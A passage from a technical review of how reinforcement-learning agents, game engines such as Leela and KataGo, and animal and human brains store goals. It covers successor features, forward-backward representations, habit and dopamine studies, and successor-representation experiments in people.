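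### Storing how long the game will last

Discounting later wins would have helped the ChessBench networks finish won games, but their stored values would no longer have been chances of winning. Leela avoids this trade-off by predicting the number of moves left as a separate output, so its search can favor quicker wins while its value output still predicts only the result. By default, the search uses game length only when the score, on a scale from −1 to 1, is above 0.8 or below −0.8, and it adjusts the score by at most 0.03.

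Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a newer engine that predicts the probabilities of a win, draw and loss, but softens its training targets for positions far from the end of the game. The stored probabilities therefore depend partly on how soon the result will come, and a user who wanted to change the value of a draw would be working with probabilities that already include a preference for early results. Braun considers the benefit of softening unresolved. The engine has a rating of 3251 when it searches 100,000 times per move and 1658 when it plays from its policy head alone.

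### KataGo's map of the final board

In Go, the player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so the result depends on who owns each point. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) trained the program KataGo to predict the winner, the final score difference and the owner of every point. The ownership predictions are a predictive map of the final board.

Wu added the score and ownership predictions mainly to speed up learning. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show the network where the mistake was, but the ownership of that corner does. When Wu removed both predictions, KataGo's rating after about two days of training was 1139 instead of 1329, and it took 1.65 times as long to reach 1139 as it did with them.

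KataGo's search also uses the predicted score to choose moves. It gives a final score difference x a worth of

±1 + c · (2/π) · arctan[(x − x₀)/b]

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, x₀ is the score difference the network expects at the start of the search, b is the width of the board, and c sets the weight given to points. On a full-size board (b = 19) with c = 0.4, a line of play that is certain to finish 10 points better than expected gains about 0.12, as much as a rise of 6 percentage points in the chance of winning. The arctangent levels off, so KataGo gains little by gambling on a huge margin. Changing c changes the goal of the search immediately. (Wu lowered it from 0.5 to 0.4 two days into the main training run.) After a large change, though, the policy head and the predictions would still reflect the old goal, as with Leela's DrawScore.

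KataGo's network receives another part of its goal as an input: komi, the number of bonus points the second player gets. Komi determines which final positions count as wins. Wu varied it from game to game during training, so the policy head can adjust to a new komi, while Leela's policy head cannot adjust to a new draw score. Most training games used a komi close to 7, so KataGo trained much less on extreme values.

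### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the general form of this idea. They describe each step by a list of features, φ, such as "picked up a can" and "picked up a bottle". A second list, w, gives the worth of each feature. The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its worth:

r = φ · w

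The action value under a policy π is the expected sum of discounted rewards. Because w doesn't change from step to step, it can come outside the sum:

Q(s,a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φₜ · w] = E[Σₜ γᵗ φₜ] · w = ψ(s,a) · w

The successor features ψ(s,a) are the expected discounted total of each feature after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. If reward is a weighted sum of the features, a new goal changes only the weights w, and the dot product of ψ(s,a) and the new w gives the action's new value under π. The agent can learn ψ by temporal-difference learning, treating each feature as if it were a reward. If the agent isn't given the new w, it can estimate w from a sample of rewards, which is much easier than relearning the values.

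Leela's win, draw and loss chances are a special case of successor features. The features are 0 until the game ends, when they record a win, a draw or a loss. With no discounting, ψ lists these three chances, and w is (1, ½, 0) in normal chess and (1, 0, 0) for White in Armageddon. Barreto and colleagues compare a change in w to an animal becoming thirsty instead of hungry.

Successor features depend on the policy, like any predictive map. In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) tested an agent with a single set of successor features on a 10×10 grid. When the goal moved by one square, the agent recovered much faster than one that stored only action values. They then moved the goal from corner to corner. If the agent acted almost at random each time the goal moved and gradually became less random,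 it reached the goal in 34.5 steps on average, compared with 99.5 for the agent with action values. But if it chose 30% of its actions at random throughout, it learned to reach only the first corner. It ran out of time on the others and succeeded again when the goal returned to the first.

### Combining several policies

Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing successor features for several policies and choosing among them, a method called generalized policy improvement.

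Suppose a recycling robot has time to empty one bin. The kitchen has one bin with 10 cans and another with 6 cans and 6 bottles. The hall has one bin with 9 cans and another with 11 bottles. The robot has learned a policy for collecting cans and a policy for collecting bottles. The can policy goes to the kitchen and takes the 10 cans, and the bottle policy goes to the hall and takes the 11 bottles. For each policy, the robot has also stored what it would collect if it went to the other room first and then followed that policy.

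Now cans and bottles become equally valuable, so w = (1, 1). The robot multiplies each stored prediction by the new w:

| First move | Then follow the can policy | Then follow the bottle policy |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 10 cans: worth 10 | 6 cans, 6 bottles: worth 12 |
| Hall | 9 cans: worth 9 | 11 bottles: worth 11 |

The robot goes to the kitchen because that first move has the highest number in the table. There it repeats the calculation and empties the mixed bin, for a total of 12. Following the can policy throughout would have earned 10, and the bottle policy 11. The robot does better than either because it has a prediction of what the bottle policy would do in the kitchen, a room that policy would never have entered by itself.

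The method guarantees that the robot does at least as well as the best of its stored policies, but the result may still be far from the best possible. If the hall also had a bin with 8 cans and 8 bottles, neither policy would use it, since one leads to the 9 cans and the other to the 11 bottles. The table would stay the same, and the robot would go to the kitchen for 12 when it could have had 16. The map in the decision tree missed a new reward for the same reason. Storing more policies makes this failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

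The guarantee also weakens when the stored values contain errors. If each can be wrong by up to ε, the new policy may fall short of the best old one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when γ = 0.9.

Barreto and colleagues also bound how far the new policy can fall short of the best possible one. Apart from errors in the stored values, the gap is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest size of φ times the distance from the new w to the nearest w for which the agent has learned the best policy. For example, if γ is 0.9 and φ and w have a length of at most 1, the total reward lies between −10 and 10. If the new w is 0.1 away from the nearest learned one, the new policy falls short by at most 2. At a distance of 1, the bound is 20, which is uninformative because the total rewards of any two policies differ by at most 20 anyway.

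They tested the method in four rooms containing three types of object, and changed the objects' rewards 250 times. Their agent collected more than twice as much reward as one that reused old policies in a simpler way. The simpler agent collected about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning, which learns a single table of action values. All the agents kept learning during each task, so these scores partly measure learning speed. In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained on 4 of 12 targets also got better at reaching the other 8. This is closer to a test without retraining, although the researchers gave it the distances to all 12 targets as features.

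### A policy for every reward the agent can represent

Generalized policy improvement still requires someone to choose the features and the training goals. Touati and Ollivier (*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, 2021) developed a method that learns its own features and prepares a policy for every reward those features can express. Their method uses two networks and a goal vector z, a list of d numbers that describes the current reward.

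The backward network B turns each state s′ into a list of d numbers. The forward network F does the same for a state, an action and a goal vector. When multiplied together, the two lists predict how often the agent will visit s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z:

F(s,a,z) · B(s′) ≈ expected discounted visits to s′, divided by how common s′ is in the training data

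Training uses no rewards. The agent picks goal vectors at random, observes the results of its actions, and updates both networks with temporal-difference learning.

Given a reward r, the agent calculates its goal vector z by averaging r(s)B(s) over the states in the training data. In each state, it then takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z) · z. This product sums the expected visits to every state, weighted by reward, so it equals the action's value under the policy for z. The policy therefore always takes the action with the highest value under that same policy, which makes it optimal if the predictions are exact.

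The goal is now an input to the predictive map as well as to the choice of action. In the decision tree, the agent would now handle change (b), where the reward for outcome 4 rose to 40. The new reward gives a new z, and the map for that z predicts that the agent will take outcome 4 when it reaches state 2. But the agent would still fail change (c), where the exits swapped, because the rewards, and therefore z, stay the same and both networks still reflect the old exits.

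Touati and Ollivier tested the method in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in Ms. Pac-Man, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen. With a large enough d, it matched an agent trained specifically to reach goals. It could also do tasks that the goal-reaching agent couldn't, such as going to the nearer of two targets. For that task, z is the sum of B at the two targets. Touati and Ollivier show example routes for these tasks but don't report success rates.

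A short goal vector can't represent every reward. In one of the mazes, an agent with d = 25 often stopped next to its goal because its predictions blurred neighbouring squares. The vector can also lose a reward entirely. Suppose a corridor has three squares and B stores one number for each, −1, 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at both ends gives z = (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0, the same as no reward.

In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that an exact solution needs at least one number in z for every state-action pair. With fewer, there are always some rewards for which the errors in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large.

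### Humanoid robots and benchmark scores

Much of the work on these agents in 2025 and 2026 concerned humanoid bodies. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) describes Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body. Its training method, FB-CPR, adds a network that steers the policies towards movements recorded from people. After training, Meta Motivo can imitate a motion, reach a pose or pursue a combination of rewards without further learning or planning. *BFM-Zero* (2025) builds on FB-CPR to control a humanoid robot, and users can give the robot a motion to track or a reward to maximize.

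Zheng and colleagues compared methods on simpler simulated bodies and robot arms. They suspected that forward-backward training is unstable because F predicts where the policy will go, while the policy itself depends on F. Even in a world with three states and three actions, the standard method hadn't reached the correct predictions after 100,000 training steps.

Their alternative, one-step FB, learns a single predictive map for the policy that collected the data. It then prepares a policy for each goal vector by choosing the action with the highest value according to that map. Neither method trained on the test rewards:

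| Group of tasks | Standard forward-backward | One-step |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 |
| Robot arm (Jaco) | 10 | 22 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 |
| Moving one cube | 2 | 3 |

One-step FB scored higher in eight of the ten groups Zheng and colleagues tested, though several of the differences were small. This is surprising because its map assumes that after the first action the agent will return to its behavior during data collection. The map learned from random choices in the decision tree made a similar assumption and still handled two of the three changes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fall short when reaching the best policy takes several rounds of improvement from the original one.

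Both methods did badly at moving a cube, where a method that learns distances to goals scored 30. So an agent that can in principle accept any reward may do worse than a more specialized one on the task it is needed for.

### Doors, rough ground and rewards that run out

An agent can follow a new goal only if its stored features distinguish the outcomes that matter. Leela's predicted chances of a win, draw or loss can't help a user who wants it to keep its queen. The humanoid controllers have a similar limitation. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out that the backward network in BFM-Zero's controller receives only the robot's own joints, position and movement. Users therefore can't give the controller a reward for opening a door or pushing a cube. *I-BFM* (2026) addresses this by including objects and contacts in the model.

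Like any predictive map, successor features go out of date when the world itself changes, so Barreto and colleagues assume that only rewards change. *P-BFM* (2026) handles one kind of change, rough ground, by keeping the goal vector independent of the terrain and giving the policy information about the ground ahead, so the same goal vector can produce different steps on stairs and on a flat floor. The policy is trained to respond to terrain, and the method does not correct a map after the world has changed.

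A third problem arises when a reward can be collected only once, like food that an animal eats. *A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani, 2021) shows that successor features can then favour the wrong policy because they count every visit. Suppose one policy reaches the food in two steps and never returns, while another takes six steps and then comes back every second step. With γ = 0.9, the predicted discounted visits are 0.9² = 0.81 for the quick policy and 0.9⁶/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.80 for the slow one. If the food gives a reward of 1 on the first visit only, the true values are 0.81 and 0.53, so the agent should choose the quick policy. Setting the reward to zero after the first visit wouldn't fix this, because the agent would already have taken the slow route.

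Moskovitz and colleagues instead store the expected discount at the moment of first arrival, which gives 0.81 and 0.53 directly. They compared these predictions with successor features on a version of Mountain Car in which the agent had to choose which of several fixed policies would reach a new goal soonest. Successor features overestimated the values and led the agent to favour policies that slowed down near the goal. First-arrival predictions led to nearly optimal choices, but they underestimate value when a reward keeps coming back, because they count it only once.

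## Rats and mice: whether a habit stores values or only actions

Psychologists use outcome devaluation, the animal version of the reward test, to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. An experimenter makes a food unwanted and checks whether the animal still works for it. If it does, the animal is relying on something it stored earlier, which could be an estimate of how good the action is or just a tendency to perform it.

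### Making a pellet unwanted

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. The rats also received another food that they didn't have to work for. The researchers then let some of the rats eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds, these rats ate fewer pellets. Rats in a comparison group also became ill, but not after eating pellets.

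Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. Those with an aversion to the pellets pressed less.

The test takes place without pellets so that a rat can't relearn what pressing is worth. The rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

In 1982, Adams found that this effect disappears with enough practice. Heavily trained rats kept pressing despite their aversion. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes this persistence as a basic feature of habit, and adds that well-trained animals also persist when the action no longer produces the outcome. Results in people are less consistent. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (Shimomura, Kato and Morita, 2021) notes that even people with addictions often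 respond to devaluation.

A heavily trained rat would keep pressing whether it had stored a value for pressing or only a tendency to press, since it would have learned either one before the illness. The stored values and the stored policy led to the same mistakes in the decision tree. Outcome devaluation can therefore show that a rat isn't planning, but not whether it has stored values or a policy.

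### Learning from reward or from repetition

Both explanations go back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike. His law of effect held that actions followed by reward become more likely, while his law of exercise held that people tend to repeat their actions regardless of reward, according to *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*.

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed the standard value account. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* summarizes it as a competition between a planning system in the cortex, which learns how actions lead from state to state, and a habit system in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. The more certain system wins. The habit system learns by ordinary temporal differences:

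Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The learning rate α sets how far the stored value moves after each action. The part in brackets is the *reward prediction error*, the difference between what the action turned out to be worth and what the animal expected.

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig put forward a value-free account in 2019. In their model, the animal stores a habit strength H for each action in each situation, and updates it by a rule of this form:

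H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[x(a) − H(s,a)]

The number x(a) is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for the others. The bracket is now an *action prediction error*, which is large when the animal does something it doesn't usually do in that situation. Reward doesn't appear in the rule, so H tracks only how often the animal has recently taken each action.

A value-free habit can't discover which actions are good. Another system has to choose well at first, and the habit learns to repeat those choices. If that system is a planner, the habit is a distilled policy, much like AlphaZero's policy head. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a variant in which the habit copies the other system's full set of action probabilities instead of the single action taken. If the animal samples its actions from those probabilities, copying either one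 produces nearly the same habit over many trials.

The value and value-free accounts predict different choices when the action an animal has performed most often is not the one that gives the largest reward. Suppose a rat's box contains one lever at a time, in random order. The left lever appears 90 times and gives one drop of juice per press, and the right lever appears 30 times and gives two. Then both levers appear together. With α = 0.1, the learned values are about 1.0 for the left lever and 1.9 for the right, so a rat that stores values presses the right one. If the rat treats the box as one situation throughout, its habit strengths are about 0.75 for left and 0.25 for right, so a rat that relies on these strengths presses the left one.

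In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) tested people, varying the frequency of a response independently of its value. Responses made more often became stronger habits. These habits had little relation to habit as measured by value-based methods, so the repetition-based and value-based accounts may describe different behaviors.

Balleine and Dezfouli object to the value-free account, citing an experiment in which rats learned two sequences of actions. Devaluing a food had no effect on the individual actions, which looked like habits, but the rats less often performed the whole sequence that led to that food. If repetition alone had built the sequences, they should have persisted too. However, a planner might choose the sequence while habits carry out its steps, in which case the steps could still be value-free habits.

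### Storing a policy that reward has trained

An animal could also learn a policy directly from reward, as in policy-gradient models. In *Value-free reinforcement learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) argue that these models explain several behavioural and neural findings more simply than models in which the animal compares learned values.

In a basic version, the agent stores a preference h for each action and chooses by the softmax rule with a temperature of 1. After taking action a and collecting a total reward R, it makes the change

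h(s,a) ← h(s,a) + αR[1 − π(a|s)]

and lowers the preference for every other action b by αRπ(b|s). A large reward makes the action much more likely, and no reward leaves the preferences as they were.

The table compares the three rules for a rat with two options, pressing a lever or doing something else. The rat starts with a 50% probability of pressing, or an expected reward of 1 if it stores values. α is 0.1.

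| How the rat learns | Stored for pressing | After a press that earns 2 | After a press that earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From reward, storing a value | Value of 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| From reward, storing a policy | Probability of 50% | 55% | 50% |
| From repetition | Habit strength of 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

After a rewarded press, all three rats have a stronger reason or tendency to press again. Only an unrewarded press separates them. (Many policy-gradient methods subtract the expected reward from R, so that a disappointing result makes the action less likely.)

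Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that this does not get rid of values. The total reward R is an estimate of the action's value, based on a single run. The agent uses it to adjust the policy and then discards it, so learning still requires values even though the agent doesn't consult them when it acts.

They also explain why this is easy to miss. Many laboratory tasks consist of single choices with immediate payoffs, where an action's value equals its expected immediate reward. But suppose a rat has to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. The press earns nothing immediately, so the rule strengthens it only if R includes the food that comes later.

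The distinction between learning and acting matters more than the label "value-free" for working out where a trained animal's goal is held. If an animal acts only on a trained policy, as Dreamer's actor does, good value estimates don't help it until further learning changes that policy.

### Dopamine and the learning of actions

Devaluation can't show whether a habit stores values or only actions, so neuroscientists have looked at the signals that train habits. The standard theory is that brief bursts of dopamine in the striatum signal reward prediction errors. But an actor-critic agent such as Dreamer can use the same error to train both its values and its policy, so finding the error in the brain doesn't show whether it trains values, a policy or both.

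In 2011, Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw used brain scans to try to tell whether people choosing between two options learn the options' values or only which one to prefer. After each choice, participants saw the reward they had received and the one they would have received from the other option. Learning the chosen option's value requires comparing its reward with the expected reward, while a preference can be learned by comparing the two rewards directly. Responses in the striatum went in opposite directions for the received and forgone rewards and didn't depend on the expected reward, which fits learning a preference. Fox and Loewenstein cite this study as part of the evidence that the case for stored values in the brain is weaker than researchers once thought.

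In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) followed nine thirsty mice from their first training trial. A tone sounded for half a second, and sweetened water arrived one second after it ended, whatever the mouse did. The mice learned to collect the water faster, partly by licking before it arrived. A model that directly learned a policy fitted their behaviour better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters.

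Dopamine recordings showed that mice with the largest responses to water in the first 100 trials were the slowest to collect it after 700 trials, with a correlation of 0.81 between the early response and the later delay. If dopamine were the error that drives learning, larger responses should have made the mice faster. Coddington and colleagues propose that dopamine instead sets how much a mouse learns from each trial, while another signal determines the direction of the change.

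To test whether dopamine reinforces whatever a mouse has just done, experimenters used light to activate dopamine neurons when the water arrived, roughly doubling the natural response. Five mice received this stimulation only on trials when they licked early, and six others only on trials when they didn't. If dopamine reinforced the preceding action, the first group should have learned to lick early more often, but it ended up doing so less often than the second group.

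The learning-rate explanation predicts this result. A mouse that licks early is performing well, so random variation mostly makes its performance worse than expected, and magnifying what it learns from those trials discourages early licking. A mouse that doesn't lick early is performing badly, so random variation mostly improves its performance, and magnifying what it learns encourages it to lick early.

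Stimulation several times stronger than the natural response had the opposite effect, increasing early licking. It also taught mice to produce a dopamine response to a flash of light that predicted the stimulation, while stimulation close to natural levels did not. Coddington and colleagues point out that strong stimulation is common in this field, so some earlier evidence that dopamine teaches values may reflect unnaturally large signals. However, their experiments used small groups of mice, and in their model the mouse still has to compare its performance with what it expected.

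### Copying actions into the tail of the striatum

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues found a dopamine signal that closely resembles the error in the value-free rule (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025). Their mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of tones and went to the left or right port for water. The correct side depended on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high.

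The researchers recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum in ten mice and in the ventral striatum in seven. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse received a reward and dipped when it didn't. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose mainly when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and hardly responded to the outcome.

A signal that merely accompanied movement wouldn't depend on what the mouse usually did. Greenstreet and colleagues found that this one did:

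- As mice learned the task, the response in the tail shrank, and changes in speed and turning angle explained little of the drop.
- The response was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound.
- When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the response to the same movement grew, while the ventral striatum's response to the cue shrank.
- A reward that was larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect on the signal in the tail.

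When dopamine release in the tail of the striatum was activated as mice left the central port, they became more likely over a session to choose the corresponding side. Individual pulses had no immediate effect on the choice, so the stimulation seems to have affected learning rather than movement. The same stimulation delivered at the outcome had no effect. Mice also did not prefer places where they received it, as they might have if it felt rewarding.

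Damaging the tail of the striatum before training slowed learning and lowered the best performance the mice reached (11 mice with damage, 10 controls). Removing the tail's dopamine supply had similar effects. But silencing neurons in the tail had no significant effect early in training. Consistent effects appeared only once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time, and grew as they improved. In expert mice, silencing the tail impaired performance, while silencing another part of the striatum did not.

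Greenstreet and colleagues explain this with a model that combines value-free and reward-based learning. The value-free part never learned the task alone because it repeated its initial random choices. The reward-trained actor and critic could learn the task alone, but the model learned faster with the value-free part, which began to help once choices were consistent. If the actor's stored associations faded as rewards became predictable, the value-free part gradually took over choosing actions. After training, the critic still stored expected rewards, but the model chose actions using the value-free part, which had never been trained by reward.

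This is good evidence for distillation within the brain, although the system whose choices the tail copies might not be a planner. It doesn't settle what happened in the overtrained rats, because Greenstreet and colleagues didn't test whether expert mice still went for the water once they no longer wanted it.

Studies also disagree to some extent about the dopamine signal in the part of the striatum that processes sound. *Nigrostriatal dopamine pathway regulates auditory discrimination behavior*, the earlier study, reports that the signal responds to tones, whereas Greenstreet and colleagues found no significant response to sound itself. Both conclude that it isn't a reward prediction error. The earlier study found stronger responses to ambiguous tones, which would also fit an action prediction error, since a mouse's choice is harder to predict when the tone is unclear. But it also found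 stronger responses after reward than after no reward, which the value-free rule doesn't explain.

### The remaining case for stored values

Many brain signals still look like values. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* found neurons that tracked action values in the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus. Most of them also tracked the value of the whole situation or the difference between the two actions' values, which the study used as a stand-in for policy. This overlap makes it hard to say what any one of those neurons stores, but a small number tracked action value alone.

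Claims like this have been controversial because neural activity and learned values both drift slowly over a session, so they can appear related by coincidence. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Bases* that one study criticized earlier analyses of the striatum for failing to account for this, and that later work found value signals even after correcting for it.

*Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* found signs of separate prediction errors for state values and action values in human participants who learned well. It also found clear state-value signals in part of the frontal cortex, but the evidence for action-value signals there was weaker and didn't survive the usual statistical correction.

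Dopamine in mice can also carry predicted value. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* reports that dopamine reflected the expected reward before the outcome and the prediction error afterwards, and that learning depended only on the error. Greenstreet and colleagues' recordings from the ventral striatum also fit a reward prediction error. However, Coddington and colleagues showed that their own learning-rate model can produce the same difference in dopamine responses to expected and unexpected rewards without calculating that error.

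These findings make it likely that brains store values somewhere, but not that habits consist of them. The values could serve mainly to train a policy, as a critic's values do. Some dopamine signals may train neither values nor a policy. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats also tracks errors in predicting cues with no reward attached. An animal could use such errors to learn which events follow others, which it would need to know to build a predictive map. There is evidence that people store such maps.

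### A separate value for each need

An animal that relies on stored values can pass a devaluation test if it stores a separate value for each kind of reward. Millidge and colleagues start from an experiment in which rats learned to associate one lever with sugar solution and another with extremely salty water. The experimenters then put the rats into a state that mimicked salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, without tasting the water again. A rat with only one stored value per lever should have avoided the salt lever until it tasted the water and found it better than expected.

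The proposed explanation splits reward into several kinds, called *reward bases*, such as food, water and salt. The arithmetic is that of successor features, with the kinds of reward as the features and the animal's present needs as their weights. The animal learns a separate value Vᵢ for each kind by temporal differences, and applies its needs mᵢ only when it chooses:

V(s) = Σᵢ mᵢ Vᵢ(s)

Suppose the salt lever has a stored salt value of 1 and the sugar lever a stored sugar value of 1. A well-fed rat might have a weight of 1 for sugar and −1 for salt, which makes the sugar lever worth 1 and the salt lever worth −1. If salt deprivation raises the weight for salt to 3, the salt lever becomes worth 3 and the rat approaches it at once, even though the stored values haven't changed. Leela estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss separately, so a user can change the worth of a draw in the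 same way.

Reward bases take much less memory than a predictive map. In a six-by-six grid with three kinds of reward, a map has 36 × 36 = 1,296 entries, while reward bases need only 3 × 36 = 108 values. But the animal can respond only to changes in how much it needs each kind of reward, so it can't work out the value of a reward that appears in a new place. Millidge and colleagues argue that a simple mechanism is plausible because even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to hunger and thirst.

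The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons respond more to some kinds of reward than to others. Millidge and colleagues ran what they describe as a preliminary test of this, using existing recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey, which had learned to associate different images with juice or banana. Some neurons responded more to images predicting banana and others to images predicting juice. The researchers also found signals of overall value.

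Reward bases explain the effects of hunger and salt deprivation more easily than the behavior of the rats that became ill. Lithium chloride gave those rats an aversion to one food without removing their hunger. If all foods shared a single value, the rats would have pressed less only if they valued every food less. To devalue only the pellets, the brain would need a separate value for each food and some way for illness to lower the weight on the pellets' value.

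Like successor features, the stored values depend on how the animal behaved while learning them. This makes no difference when the only choice is between two levers, but it could mislead a rat in a maze with several junctions.

Psychologists can also devalue a food by letting an animal eat its fill. If a rat's lever-pressing habit came from reward bases, a full stomach should reduce pressing however long the rat had practised. A heavily trained rat that kept pressing would have to use either a single value that ignores its present needs or a stored tendency to press.

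## People: evidence for stored predictions of future states

Outcome devaluation can't show whether an animal is planning or using a stored predictive map, because both methods adjust to a changed reward. Changing the route to the reward can distinguish the two. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested people with both kinds of change. Their two experiments are still the main evidence that people store predictions of future states, although a larger study from October 2026 conflicts with one of the key results.

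### Two sequences of pictures

In the first experiment, 58 people each played 20 short games. Each game used six pictures of faces, scenes or objects, arranged in two fixed sequences of three. Participants made no choices along the way. They watched the pictures one at a time, sorted each by category to show they were paying attention, and learned how much reward each picture carried.

The sequences can be written as 1→3→5 and 2→4→6, with picture 5 worth, for example, 10 and picture 6 worth 1. In the learning phase, participants saw both sequences from the beginning, then rated on a sliding scale which starting picture led to more reward. In the relearning phase, the sequences began at the middle pictures, 3 and 4. In eight of the games, the two final rewards had swapped (reward revaluation). In another eight, the rewards stayed the same but the links had swapped, so that 3 now led to 6 and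 4 led to 5 (transition revaluation). The other four games were controls, in which nothing changed. In the test phase, participants rated the two starting pictures again.

Both swaps make picture 2 the better start. Participants never saw pictures 1 and 2 during relearning, so to work this out they had to combine what they had just learned with their memory of how the sequences began. If they had watched 1→3→6 even once, ordinary temporal-difference learning could have started to correct the stored value of picture 1, or its row in a stored map, and a changed rating would have been much weaker evidence that they had combined the two.

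As in the decision tree, people using only stored values should respond to neither swap, planners should respond equally to both, and people using a predictive map should respond only to swapped rewards. People who mix planning with stored values would respond less than planners, but still equally to both swaps, so a difference between the two responses suggests that a map is involved.

Preferences changed slightly more after reward swaps than after link swaps. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024), which later modelled the experiment, gives the average changes as 0.52 and 0.45, where 1 would be a complete reversal. The difference was statistically reliable (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). (That paper gives a t of 10.148 for this comparison, but in the 2017 article that figure is for the comparison between reward swaps and control games.) Ratings hardly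 changed in the control games, so forgetting can't account for the changes in preference.

Neither planning alone nor a map alone explains the results. People who only planned would have shown no gap, and people who only used a map would have scored zero after link swaps. Momennejad and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which each rating is a weighted average of the ratings that planning and the map would each produce. Since the map contributes no change after a link swap, the averages of 0.52 and 0.45 imply a weight of only about 13% on the map.

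People also took longer to respond after link swaps than after reward swaps (t(57) = 2.08). They may have planned more when the map was wrong, and planning takes time. But reward swaps also slowed them down relative to the control games, so part of the delay may come from dealing with any change.

### Rooms in a castle

The same gap could appear without a stored map if people plan but update links more slowly than rewards, perhaps because links are harder to relearn. Momennejad and colleagues designed their second experiment partly to test this, and this time the participants made choices.

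They moved a figure through the rooms of a castle. Room 1 led to room 2 or room 3, and each of those offered a choice of two end rooms containing rewards. At first, the richest end room could be reached only through room 3. Of 115 people recruited online, 88 learned the right choices in all four versions of the game and stayed in the analysis. Each version had 39 learning trials and nine relearning trials that never began in room 1, followed by a single test choice in room 1. The versions differed in what changed during relearning:

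- *Reward revaluation:* the end room that people already preferred from room 2 became the richest.
- *Transition revaluation:* the available doors changed, so that only room 2 led to the richest end room.
- *Policy revaluation:* the poorest end room, which people had learned to avoid, became the richest. It could be reached from room 2.
- *Control:* the richest end room became richer still.

After the first three changes, people should switch from room 3 to room 2. Compared with the control version, the odds of switching were about 22 times as high after reward revaluation, 12 times as high after policy revaluation and 10 times as high after transition revaluation. The odds were significantly higher after reward revaluation than after either of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

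In the policy condition, which is the important one, only the size of a reward changed. People learned of the change by starting trials in the end rooms, as they did under reward revaluation. A planner who was slow to relearn links would have had no trouble with this, but someone with a map would, as the agent in the decision tree did when outcome 4 became valuable. The results therefore count against the slow-links explanation.

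These results don't exclude every kind of planner. In policy revaluation, people must work out a new best choice in room 2 before they can evaluate room 2 from room 1, and a planner trying to save effort might skip that step. Each person also made only one test choice per condition, so the averages could come from people who each combine a predictive map with planning, or from a group where some people plan and others don't.

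### Correcting the map between decisions

A weighted average describes the results but doesn't explain how a person would arrive at it. People may use a predictive map for every choice and correct it in quiet moments with the replay method described earlier, which Russek and colleagues call SR-Dyna.

SR-Dyna's map has a row for each pair of a state and an action. If x is a remembered pair, and x* pairs the state that followed it with whichever action now looks best, each replay updates the row for x:

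M(x,·) ← M(x,·) + α[1ₓ + γM(x*,·) − M(x,·)]

Here 1ₓ is a list with a 1 for the pair x and 0 everywhere else. Each update moves the row a fraction α of the way towards the visits the agent would make if it chose well from now on. In the decision tree, after outcome 4 rose to 40, each replay of the move from state 1 to state 2 with α = 0.1 would shift a tenth of the remaining predicted visits from outcome 5 to outcome 4. The agent would still choose wrongly after three replays but correctly after four. So if people differed in how much they had replayed, their average choices would look like a mixture of map and planner.

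Russek and colleagues tested several agents in simulated mazes. In the policy test, the agent learned to walk to a reward from two starting points, then found a larger reward in a corner that it had learned to avoid.

| Agent | New reward | Blocked passage | Larger reward in an avoided corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map learned step by step | passes | fails | fails |
| Map recomputed before each choice, assuming the old policy | passes | passes | fails |
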